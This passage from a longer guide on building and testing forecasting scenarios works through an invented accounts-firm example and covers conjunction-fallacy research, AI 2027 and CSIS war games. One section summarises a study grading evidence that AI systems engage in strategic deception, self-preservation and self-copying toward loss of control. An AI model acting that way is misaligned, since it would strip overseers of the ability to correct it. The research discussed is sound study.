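To find out how long the whole process is likely to take, she has to add up the distributions. The means simply add, to about 83 months. If the stages are independent, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add as well. The variance of one stage is its mean squared times (e^(σ²) − 1), about 245, so the total variance is about 1,224. The sum of several lognormals has no simple formula, but a single lognormal with the same mean, M, and variance, V, is a reasonable approximation. Its spread,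 s, and its median are:

s² = ln(1 + V/M²) ≈ 0.165, so s ≈ 0.406

median = M × e^(−s²/2) ≈ 76 months

To find the chance of finishing within 36 months, she works out how far that deadline lies from the median on the bell curve:

(ln 36 − ln 76) / 0.406 ≈ −1.84

About 3% of a bell curve lies below −1.84, so the firm has roughly a 3% chance of meeting the deadline.

The answer changes if the stages are perfectly correlated, so that all five take the same time. The total is then five times the duration of one stage, and its median is 60 months. The process finishes within 36 months only if each stage takes 7.2 months or less, and the chance of that is 26%. Most real processes lie between these extremes, so the table includes a middle column in which the logarithms of any two durations have a correlation of 0.5.

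| Total time for all five stages | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 83 months | 83 months | 83 months |
| Standard deviation | 35 months | 57 months | 78 months |
| Median | 76 months | 68 months | 60 months |
| Likeliest total | 65 months | 46 months | 32 months |
| Chance of finishing within 36 months | 3% | 16% | 26% |

Correlation matters because long and short delays partly cancel out when the stages are independent. If the auditor takes two years, the supplier may still settle the question of liability in four months, so most totals are fairly close to the mean. The firm then finishes early only if several stages each happen to go quickly. When the stages are correlated, a single cause, such as software that is far better than anyone expected, can speed up several of them at once. A single problem can also delay several stages, so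 the chance that the process takes more than ten years rises from 13% when the stages are independent to 19% when they are perfectly correlated.

The author should therefore look for causes that several stages share. The quality of the software affects the error rate, the auditor's confidence and the price of insurance, so a correlation of zero would be hard to defend. She can't measure the correlation, but she can report the result for a low value and a high value.

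She should also check that the stages have to happen in order. If all five could start on the first day and proceed independently, the firm would have about a 64% chance of finishing within three years. That is unrealistic here, since nobody can measure an agent's errors before connecting it to the ledger. But the firm could negotiate with its supplier and its auditor at the same time, and a story that puts those negotiations in sequence makes the process look slower than it needs to be.

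### Whether likely steps give early dates

Readers of *AI 2027* argued about this problem in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post that compared the scenario's early predictions with events. One commenter thought the scenario's authors had described the story as faster than their mode. Lifland corrected this, saying that it was faster than their median but close to the mode for most of them.

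Another commenter said he had heard the team use "mode" to mean repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. He argued that when durations have a long tail of slow outcomes, this method systematically gives a date that is too early, even compared with the most likely date for the whole process. He conceded that certain correlations between the steps might prevent this.

The accounts figures support both of his points. Adding up the most likely duration of each stage gives 32 months. If the stages are independent, the most likely total is about 65 months. If they are perfectly correlated, the most likely total is also 32 months, but the story is still fast because the median total is 60 months.

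Lifland answered that by the mode he had meant only the single most likely year for one milestone, a "superhuman coder", which is an AI that is better at programming than the best people. An author can estimate that year directly, without adding up any steps. For most other choices in a scenario, he said, the mode isn't well defined, because it depends on how the author divides up the possibilities. If there is a 20% chance that an AI ends up with the goals its developers wanted, and a 10% chance of each of eight bad goals, the good outcome is the most likely of the nine, even though there is an 80% chance of a bad one. The team dealt with cases like this by first deciding whether the AI's goals would be good or bad, and then choosing one of the more likely goals of that kind.

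This is a good answer about the date. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was roughly the lead author's median when the team began writing, so they didn't reach it by adding up steps. AI 2027's supplementary *Timelines Forecast* (2025) also has 2027 among the most likely years in all its model-based forecasts. The answer is less reassuring about the events in between. Lifland said the team partly chose whatever felt most likely at each point and partly adjusted the result so that it felt plausible overall. Choosing the most likely event at each point tends to leave out delays, a problem Max Harms also raises in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, and readers can't tell how far the adjustments made up for it.

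The most likely year can also come before the median year, as the most likely total does in every column of the table. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap is nearly two years. An author can therefore truthfully call a year the most likely one while believing that the event will probably happen later. Many readers will assume that the most likely year is also the midpoint, so she should give the median too.

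A third commenter suggested a way to choose the events. He imagined a picture in which every pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely single picture is entirely black, but nearly all pictures generated this way are about 49% white. Physicists face the same difficulty with a box of gas, so they predict quantities they can observe, such as pressure, rather than the position of every particle. Similarly, a scenario writer could decide which totals matter, such as the number of breakthroughs by a certain date, and choose a likely value for each.

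In the accounts example, the author would first settle the total time and the number of serious setbacks, then invent particular events that fit. She might decide on 68 months and two setbacks, then choose a forged invoice and a change of auditor. These events would be arbitrary, but the total time and the number of setbacks would roughly match what she expects to happen.

### What to report

Alongside the scenario, an author should state how probable it is, how probable its conclusion is by any route, and where it falls in the range of possible dates. A few words are enough for the last of these. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the scenario's writers suggests thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about one chance in five of events moving that fast or faster.

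For the accounts firm, suppose the author thinks there is a 60% chance that all five stages will succeed eventually, and uses the middle column of the table for the dates. She could write:

> The exact sequence of events in this story has a probability well below 1%. We think there is a 60% chance that a firm like this one will eventually stop reviewing routine entries, by this route or another, and about a 9% chance that it will do so within three years. If it happens, our median estimate is that it will take 68 months. In the story it takes 32 months, which is faster than about 89% of the ways it could happen.

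The 68-month median counts only the futures in which the firm eventually stops. When the futures in which it never stops are included, the median date, by which there is a 50% chance that it has stopped, is a little over ten years away. She should say which median she means, because a reader who hears only "our median is 68 months" will think she expects the change much sooner than she does.

She first claimed that this would happen within three years, but by her own figures the chance is now about one in eleven. If she wants the story to show what she expects when the change comes, she should move the ending to the sixth year and add the delays.

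## Know what a detailed story does to judgement

In the accounts example, the author has told her readers that the exact events in her story have a probability well below 1%, but they may find that hard to believe after following the firm through its negotiations with the auditor. Psychologists have found that adding a plausible cause to the description of an event can make it seem more probable, even though the event and its cause together can't be more probable than the event alone. People also come to expect an event more after imagining or explaining it, which is a problem for authors as well as readers.

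### An invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a survey of 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

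The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and the suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating. The gap was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which the forecasters put at 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Tversky and Kahneman think people are responding to the link between cause and effect. They told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second. In another version, the man who was over 55 was unrelated to the man who had had the heart attack, and only 29% made the mistake.

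Adding a motive can also make an action seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several statements about him by likelihood. When one statement was only that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the statement that he was a drug addict. With the added motive that he wanted to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the action, is fairly likely in itself, and isn't one the reader would have thought of immediately.

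A careful scenario writer tries to supply this kind of motive. In the accounts example, readers may doubt that the auditor would offer to test 300 entries himself until they learn that he wants to be able to show that somebody looked. The author should keep that reason because critics need it to challenge the event. But it will also make the event more convincing, even if she has no evidence that auditors think this way.

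Training in statistics may not protect her readers. In the most famous of these problems, Linda is 31 and outspoken, and as a student she was deeply concerned with social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% said that she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made this mistake when they rated both statements. But when people saw only one of the two, among other statements about Linda, trained and untrained people answered similarly. Readers of a published scenario are in the same position because they don't usually see the conclusion without the story.

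### Whether the forecasters made a mistake

Critics have argued that many of these answers were reasonable, because someone who sees both statements about Linda may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That reading can't explain the result in Istanbul. As the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group there saw only one statement.

Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer objected more generally in 1999 that "probable" can mean plausible or believable in everyday speech. If the question about Linda only tested logic, her description would be irrelevant, so a sensible listener assumes the experimenter means something else. They found far fewer errors when they asked how many people in a group would fit each statement. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, recounts Gigerenzer's broader claim that stating problems in terms of frequencies can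 make several supposed biases disappear.

Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that frequencies help, but they had also produced the error without using the word "probability". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to students who picked a sequence of colours that then appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another added a green to the start of that sequence. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, yet 65% of the 125 students playing for real money chose it, perhaps because its mix of colours looked more like the die. They probably didn't misunderstand what they had to do to win.

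In 2001 Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They called this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on the experiments before seeing the results. People still made conjunction errors with some of the frequency wordings, but other errors went away once the experimenters removed the unrelated statements from the list. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the findings differently. Frequency wording is therefore a useful but unreliable remedy.

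The forecasters in Istanbul can also be defended because someone who had never considered an invasion of Poland might reasonably worry more about diplomatic relations when the question mentioned one. Nobody answered both questions, so no forecaster contradicted himself, and the group with the shorter question may have given too low a figure. The experiment shows that the story was persuasive, but not which group was closer to the right probability.

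This is a good defence of the forecasters, but it doesn't help anyone trying to estimate a probability from a scenario. A question about a crisis in Berlin might have raised the estimate too. If readers hadn't thought of either scenario, their estimate would depend on which one they happened to hear.

It matters little to an author whether her readers misjudge a scenario's probability or just use the word loosely, because loose use can still mislead others. An official may call a scenario "quite probable" when she means that it is coherent, and the minister she briefs may take it as a forecast.

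Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary life. They accept scenarios for uses such as stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but object to making them the main way of estimating probabilities. One reason is that when each step of a plan is likely, the plan seems more likely to succeed than to fail, even if the two are equally probable, because it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

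### What imagining does to the person who does it

The first experiment in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) had 97 participants and took place before the 1976 American presidential election. Some students imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Each group became more likely to predict the result it had imagined. Earlier researchers had asked people to explain events, and thought that the explanations made the events seem likelier by creating causal connections. Carroll argued that making an event easier to imagine could be enough.

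Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended this in 1982 to events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to think that event more likely to happen to them. The researchers also visited homeowners, describing the benefits of cable television to some and asking others to imagine enjoying them. When the cable company later offered a subscription, about 20% of those who had heard the description accepted, compared with about 47% of those who had imagined the benefits. So imagining can change what people do as well as what they say, though buying cable television depends on taste as much as belief.

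Koehler (1991) reviewed this literature in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and proposed that people who explain or imagine something temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. While doing so, they frame the problem, weigh the evidence and look for information in ways that favour that assumption over the alternatives. On this view, any task that requires someone to treat a hypothesis as true will make them more confident in it. Tešić and Hahn report that later research has consistently found that explaining an event raises confidence in it.

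An author who has worked on a scenario for months has treated it as true far longer than any student in these experiments. Each time she asks what happens next, she assumes everything she has written so far. The experiments therefore give some support to the AI Futures Project's worry that authors anchor on their own stories. But they were short, and most of the students were never asked to look for flaws, as an author does when she keeps asking whether the auditor would really agree.

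Koehler's explanation also suggests a risk in the conditional forecasts that Lifland and Griffin used in their workshop. Assuming the earlier stages in order to judge the next one is the kind of task that raises confidence, which is another reason for reviewers to write down an overall estimate first.

All this is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, because the two errors come from different tasks. An author who multiplies the probabilities of her scenario's stages can easily underestimate how likely the scenario is, while readers who only read the stages as a story can easily overestimate it.

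### Experts who imagined too many futures

A single story can make its own ending seem too likely. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether imagining several futures would correct this in experts, as part of the long study of political forecasting he published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005.

In exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan, experts gave probabilities for broad outcomes, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada. They then divided these outcomes into more specific scenarios and considered how each might happen. Only one of the scenarios could happen, so their probabilities should have added up to one, but the total was higher because the experts had found something to believe in each story.

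Tetlock had sorted his experts by how they thought. Those he called hedgehogs explained most events with one big idea, while foxes drew on many ideas and changed their minds more easily. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises inflated their probabilities more than the hedgehogs' and didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Foxes could see how one scenario after another might happen, while hedgehogs could dismiss any that didn't fit their theory.

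In the accounts example, the author might imagine four futures for a firm that installs an agent today. In three years, its staff may have stopped all checking, stopped checking only routine entries, continued to check everything, or abandoned the agent. If she writes a page about each and then gives them probabilities of 30%, 40%, 35% and 15%, they add up to 120%. She can divide each by 1.2 to get 25%, 33%, 29% and 12.5%, which total 100% apart from rounding, but she still doesn't know which of the original figures she inflated.

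Tetlock found scenario exercises more useful for thinking about the past. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was inevitable, and imagining other outcomes weakens that impression. The same mechanism helps here because people start out thinking the alternatives are too unlikely. An author can therefore expect extra scenarios to help most when readers are nearly certain of one future, but they may distort the judgement of readers who are already open-minded.

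### Remedies, and where they fail

The cheapest remedy is to change the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. The second number can't be higher than the first, but many students gave a higher one. The share who did so depended on the wording:

| What the students estimated | Share who made the error |
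|---|---|
| Percentages of the men | 65% |
| Percentages, including the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, including the number over 55 | 11% |

The author can adapt this by asking readers to imagine 100 firms like hers and estimate how many will stop reviewing routine entries within three years, and how many will do so after threatening to change auditor. A reader who answers 10 to the first question and 15 to the second will probably notice that the second number can't be larger, since those firms are included in the first. This is harder with a scenario about the whole world, because it is hard to picture 100 versions of the 2030s. The author also has to ask both questions, because a reader who sees only the story has nothing to compare it with.

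Another remedy is to consider the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave evidence for and against the death penalty to students who held strong views on it. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them favouring the evidence they agreed with. They were less biased when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that the alternative doesn't have to be the opposite. Participants who explained a second possible outcome gave less biased estimates than those who explained only one, if the second outcome was plausible.

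That condition matters to anyone who adds a token alternative to a scenario. A one-paragraph version in which the agent deletes the ledger on its first day won't do much to weaken a reader's belief in the main story. The author would do better to write out the version in which the auditor refuses and the firm keeps its two checkers, as carefully as she wrote the main story.

She shouldn't demand too many alternatives, though; asking for two or three is safer. In one experiment by Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues, people who recalled 6 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled 12. Twelve occasions were hard to recall, and people seemed to take the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. A critic who struggles to list twelve ways the accounts story could fail might similarly decide that it is sound.

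Showing readers several complete scenarios has had mixed results. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that people who read conflicting scenarios expressed more uncertainty about the future than people who read only one. That helps if the readers were overconfident, but it doesn't necessarily make their forecasts more accurate. In 1987, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol found that using multiple scenarios did not improve the accuracy of sales forecasts.

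Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found in 2019 that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could worsen both their forecasts of demand for a product and their decisions about how much to make. In related work, the same group found that seeing a best case alongside a worst case changes how people judge each of them (a contrast effect), so a pair of extremes can also distort estimates.

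Demand forecasters usually have past sales data, and a vivid story can distract them from it. Someone thinking about superhuman AI has no such record, so several scenarios might harm their judgement less, or help it more. But the experiments don't show that, and an author who publishes a hopeful ending beside a frightening one shouldn't assume that readers will settle on a sensible estimate in between.

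### Readers of scenarios about AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how reading *AI 2027*, or any comparable scenario, changes the probabilities that readers give to its events. The critic Gary Marcus has cited the research on conjunctions to criticize *AI 2027*, but the Linda and Poland experiments used texts of a very different length and kind. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of writing.

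Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, compared the views of 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. There was overwhelming evidence that readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively. They also lost some confidence in safety testing. The evidence favoured little or no change in their views on whether AI would replace human workers, and was inconclusive about any change in their views on whether humans might lose control of AI.

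So reading alarming articles in one sitting can change whether people think AI is good for society, without clearly changing what they expect it to do. But Hou and colleagues measured the change within one group, so part of it might come from answering a survey twice or guessing what the researchers wanted. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys.

Some experts may be almost as open to persuasion as the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four readings, including a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a news article that didn't mention existential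 risk. The design suits the study of scenarios, but it left only about 28 people per reading, too few to detect small differences.

The largest recent experiments compare people who read a story with people who help to write one. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks about a person's life, writes the opening of a story in which an event affects them, and suggests short continuations as they write the rest. One experiment had 1,007 participants and a story about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. The other had 894 participants and a story in which hackers had attacked the satellites that everyday services depend on. Some participants wrote the story with the system, others read a prepared story on a related subject, and a third group used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

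The table shows how much higher the people who wrote about the risk scored than each of the other groups, in standard deviations.

| | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with readers | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for policy, compared with readers | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

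Subtracting one row from another gives a rough estimate of the effect of reading alone. Readers of the satellite story felt about half a standard deviation closer to the risk than people who had written about something else, but their support for policy was only about 0.13 higher. Reading made no visible difference to support for science funding. A story can apparently make a danger feel real without much changing what people want done about it.

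The writers changed their views more than the readers did, as the older research on imagination would predict. But the written stories were also personal, and the prepared ones weren't, so the experiments can't separate the effect of writing a story from the effect of the story being about your own commute. People who knew little about a subject generally changed their views more. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the effects immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long they lasted.

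The experiments also show that detail can make a story less convincing. The science-funding story specified a wait of 14 months for an appointment. Participants often mentioned this figure when asked what had worked, but also when asked what hadn't, because some thought it absurdly long. Of the substantive complaints about the satellite story, 37% concerned plausibility, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Tversky and Kahneman's details were short and easy to accept, but a long scenario contains hundreds of details, and a reader who knows that one is wrong may distrust the rest.

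Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people whether they could imagine the risk and whether it felt relevant to their lives, but not how probable they thought it was. Making the risk feel closer could correct a habit of ignoring satellites, or it could exaggerate a remote danger. To find out which, researchers would have to ask people for the probabilities of events whose outcomes are already known, or wait for the outcomes, and then check whether the story had made the estimates more accurate.

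### Language models that forecast

If an author distrusts her own judgement and asks a language model how probable her scenario is, the context she gives can shift the estimate. In *OptimismBench* (2026), a set of tests for bias in such estimates, adding one sentence of positive context raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 percentage points, and a negative sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. With either sentence, GPT-5.4 remained too optimistic and Claude Sonnet too pessimistic.

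Some of that movement may be justified, since a sentence of context can be evidence. But in a second test, where estimates should have moved steadily in one direction as the evidence grew stronger, five models' estimates went the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases.

Across 50 items, the same five models rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts at most 10% of the time. They did far better than the students who read about Linda, but that performance may not carry over to a whole scenario. A model can follow the rule when it compares two short statements and still give too high a probability after reading twenty pages of reasons why the auditor would agree. The author can check for this by asking a model about the bare conclusion in one conversation and the full story in another, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their two groups in Istanbul.

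## Test the case before relying on it

The accounts example is now so familiar to its author that nothing in it surprises her. Six tests can show her where it is weak. She can do all six before she publishes, most of them alone.

| Test | What it detects | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Change one load-bearing assumption at a time | A conclusion that rests on one convenient choice | A change that the evidence allows reverses the conclusion, and the claim doesn't mention that assumption |
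| Run a second case from the other end of the target population | A claim wider than its evidence | The outcome differs there, and the claim covers both cases |
| Write a rival story with the opposite outcome, in equal detail | Persuasion that comes from the telling | The author can't name a step where the rival has weaker evidence |
| Let other people play the actors | Moves the author never considered | Players who know the actors' interests keep leaving the plot, and the ending changes |
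| Extract dated predictions with probabilities | A story vague enough to fit any outcome | No prediction could turn out wrong or, later, the most confident ones do |
| Grade the evidence behind each step | A weak step hidden among strong ones | A load-bearing step has no evidence, or has evidence against it |

### One change at a time, then another firm

In the latest version, the auditor tests 300 entries a year for an extra £15,000, a named employee approves payments above £50,000, and the staff stop reviewing routine entries. The table below changes one detail at a time and then replaces the firm with a bank and a shop, because the author's original claim was about company accounts departments in general. The results are invented, like the firm, but a real author would have to take each one from interviews or documents.

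| Change | What happens | Do staff still stop reviewing routine entries? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm makes doors instead of garden furniture | The invoices and the auditor are much the same | Yes |
| The auditor charges £30,000 for his tests | The firm still saves £40,000 a year | Yes |
| The auditor's insurer won't let him rely on his own sample | He insists on staff review, and the firm keeps both checkers | No |
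| The firm keeps its records in three systems | The agent can't match orders to invoices, so somebody checks them | No |
| Second case: a regulated bank | Named managers answer to the regulator for the controls, so they keep people checking | No |
| Second case: a small retailer | It needs no audit, but the owner reads every entry to see whether the shop is making money | No |

The result for three systems is serious because the author's survey found that only 35% of firms keep their records in a single system. She can't say how serious the insurer's ban is until she asks some insurers.

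The retailer's row is the most useful. She had thought of the auditor as the main obstacle, but a business without an auditor still checks its books, because the owner learns something from them. Managers in larger firms may do the same. Her premises don't include this reason for checking, and she could have varied them for months without finding it.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

A war game from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, is a larger example of these tests. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) asked whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 would succeed. Players moved the forces on a map, while fixed rules and dice determined the results of combat. The team ran the game 24 times.

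Three of the runs used a base scenario, which gave every assumption the value the team thought most likely after interviews and a literature review. The team defends each of these values in its report. For example, to support the assumption that the United States joins the war at once, it cites America's long ties with Taiwan, a law that calls the use of force against the island a matter of "grave concern", and the American defence of Kuwait in 1991. It also describes circumstances in which a president might stay out or wait two weeks.

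The other 21 runs each changed at least one assumption. The team had identified 25 assumptions that mattered, and even two values for each would give 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.5 million. It chose alternatives that seemed likely to have a large effect, or that replaced a value it was unsure of.

One such doubt concerned ship defences. The base scenario gives each interceptor a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile, which is roughly what published tests suggest. Two interceptors then have a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²), and after other defences and malfunctions, only about 7% of supersonic missiles hit a ship. But in past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27%, so the team played some games with a 25% hit rate. Worse defences on both sides helped Taiwan, because China had far more ships exposed. The direction of that effect would have been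 hard to guess without playing the game.

Other assumptions that sounded important made little difference. Giving the Americans better pilots and stealth fighters barely changed the results, because about 90% of the aircraft they lost were on the ground when missiles hit them.

Most of the 21 runs changed several assumptions at once. This makes it harder to tell which one caused a result, but it can reveal combined effects that single changes would miss. The United States has thousands of JASSM-ER long-range missiles, but nobody outside the government can be sure that they can hit a moving ship. If they can't, American players could still fire them at Chinese ports and airfields, unless Washington had forbidden strikes on the mainland. Losing both uses did more harm than losing either one would suggest. An author whose conclusion depends on five assumptions has only ten pairs to test, so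 she can start with single changes and then combine the ones that mattered.

A single run could have been badly misleading. In one game, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast while invading Taiwan, and lost the whole invasion fleet in one turn. If the team had stopped there, it would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless, but other Chinese strategies did much better. The three base runs also differed a good deal, even though they shared every assumption. America lost 168 aircraft in one and 372 in another. Two of the runs ended in quick defeats for China, while in the third Chinese troops captured the port of Tainan and held out for three weeks.

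### An opposite ending, and other people's decisions

China did better in the pessimistic games but never won a clear victory in them. So Cancian and colleagues asked what would have to be true for China to win even if Taiwan fought and America joined in. In their scenario, "Ragnarok", Japan stays neutral and refuses America the use of its bases, and China also neutralises the American bombers. China won. The team considers this scenario unlikely, but it shows which assumptions the main result depends on.

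The accounts author can work backwards from an ending in which the firm keeps both checkers. Perhaps an agent at another company pays £400,000 against forged invoices, this alarms the insurers of audit firms, and every auditor in the region insists on staff review. She should give each of these events a reason, evidence and an alternative, as she did in her own story. The rival story has better evidence on the most important step, because nine of her 12 audit partners already say they would refuse, even without a scandal. Her story therefore fails this test as an account of what most firms will do, though it can still describe what one firm might do.

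Other people can help test a scenario because its author gets used to her own moves. Cancian and colleagues found that the staff who ran the game tended to settle on a few favourite strategies. Outside players brought new ideas, most of them worse but some better. They also corrected facts, as when several with experience in the Pacific pointed out that America always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, and the team changed the game's starting forces to match.

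For the accounts example, the author needs perhaps four people and an afternoon. She should tell each of them what their actor wants and knows, but not how the story ends. An insurance broker who plays the insurer might refuse to cover the agent until the firm has shown a year of checked accounts, which would add a year to the story. She should also repeat the exercise with different people. If the firm succeeds with one group and fails with the next, the only reason may be that the person playing the auditor in the second group was more stubborn.

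The team assumed that China would invade and that Taiwan would fight, so none of the 24 games tested either assumption. The team says that modelling an invasion doesn't make one probable, and that China might choose a blockade instead. *Lights Out?*, a later CSIS report, examined a blockade in 26 games. The number of games China lost in the invasion study isn't the probability that an invasion would fail, because the team chose to run many pessimistic games. The base scenario had gone well for Taiwan, and the team wanted to see how much bad luck it would take to change that result.

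### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Stories often include statements that have a date but are too vague to mark right or wrong. In one scenario from *The future of AI*, a set of stories by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), accountants "rely daily on financial AI agents" by late 2025. Some accountants surely did, but whether the statement is true depends on how many the writers meant.

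The accounts author can do better by adding a number, a date and a probability. For example, she could predict a 50% chance that at least 5 of her 12 audit partners will accept accounts that no employee has reviewed when she interviews them again in 18 months, up from 3 now. This prediction is useful because her story and its rival imply different results, and because she will know the result well before the story ends. A prediction that AI agents will make fewer mistakes next year would be much less useful, since that is a premise of both stories.

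She can score each prediction by squaring the difference between her probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If she gave 90% to something that never happened, she scores 0.81, while 60% would have scored 0.36. One score is weak evidence of how well she predicts, so she needs a dozen or more predictions, as readers of *AI 2027* had when they began to grade it.

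### Two meanings of "plausible"

Authors who can't defend a probability for their scenario often call it plausible. Two papers from October 2026 give precise but different definitions of "plausible".

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use it to describe evidence. They consider scenarios in which an AI seeks power and its developers can no longer reliably predict or steer it. They took from earlier writing on such scenarios eight properties the AI might need, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They graded 19 recent experimental studies of those properties.

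Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A single rating of "insufficient" made the study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, mostly cautious ratings made it weak and mostly good ratings made it strong. The evidence then made the property more or less plausible, depending on what the study found.

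Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest evidence. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results, so self-copying remained speculative. They rated situational awareness, roughly an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible, but a more generous marker would have rated it weakly plausible and a stricter one highly implausible. No study scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

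Uuk and colleagues rightly insist that "weakly plausible" isn't a probability. Responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger were great. The studies also cover only models released up to mid-2025, which are already out of date.

The overall verdict is harder to interpret than the individual grades, because the paper doesn't model how the properties combine. Its summary calls them necessary for loss of control. If an AI needed all eight, the worst grade would matter most, and a verdict that reflects the majority would be too generous. If it didn't need some of them, the verdict may be fair.

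Someone who has written a particular story knows which steps it needs, so she can grade the evidence for each step and report the worst grade. In the accounts example, there is good evidence for the cost of the two checkers, because it comes from the firm's payroll. The evidence for the auditor's behaviour is relevant but thin, because it comes from 12 interviews about an imaginary client. The managers' decision to stop checking is an assumption. Even with solid payroll figures, the story is therefore speculative until she talks to some managers.

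Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, call a scenario plausible if it can happen, whether or not it is likely. Their program, also called Polyscene, writes scenarios from a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can occur, and effects, which change the situation. A sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is a possible story if:

- the preconditions of each action are true in the situation that the earlier actions have left
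- the sequence as a whole obeys certain constraints
- n is no greater than a limit that the analyst sets.

The constraints catch contradictions that preconditions miss. In an example based on the 1973 oil crisis, a united cartel imposes an embargo and later splits up. Each action is possible when it occurs, but the result is a divided cartel still enforcing an embargo, which makes no sense. The analyst therefore adds a rule that an embargo can be in force only while the cartel is united. The accounts story needs a similar rule. The auditor might accept the firm's plan in March, the firm might stop checking in April, and the auditor might change his mind in June. Without a rule that checking can stay off only while the auditor agrees, the story could continue with checking still off after he changes his mind.

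The program also looks for variety, producing one story for each different outcome it can reach within the limit rather than searching for the most likely story. The researchers tried it on six countries, starting from their relations on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events. The countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. The program produced eight stories, in which five of the pairs went to war. Three of those wars had broken out by January 2026, and no other wars had broken out among the six countries. In a second trial, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

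Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time, so the result is better than chance. But a newspaper reader who picked the five pairs on the worst terms in 2021 might have done as well. The researchers also didn't publish their list of possible actions until after the wars, so hindsight may have helped them choose it.

The two definitions can give different results for the same story. A story can meet Abdelwahed and colleagues' conditions even if there is no evidence that anyone would act as it describes. Uuk and colleagues would give a poor grade to a real danger that nobody has measured. An author who writes "plausible" should say whether she means that nothing rules the story out or that evidence supports it.

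### What a set of scenarios adds

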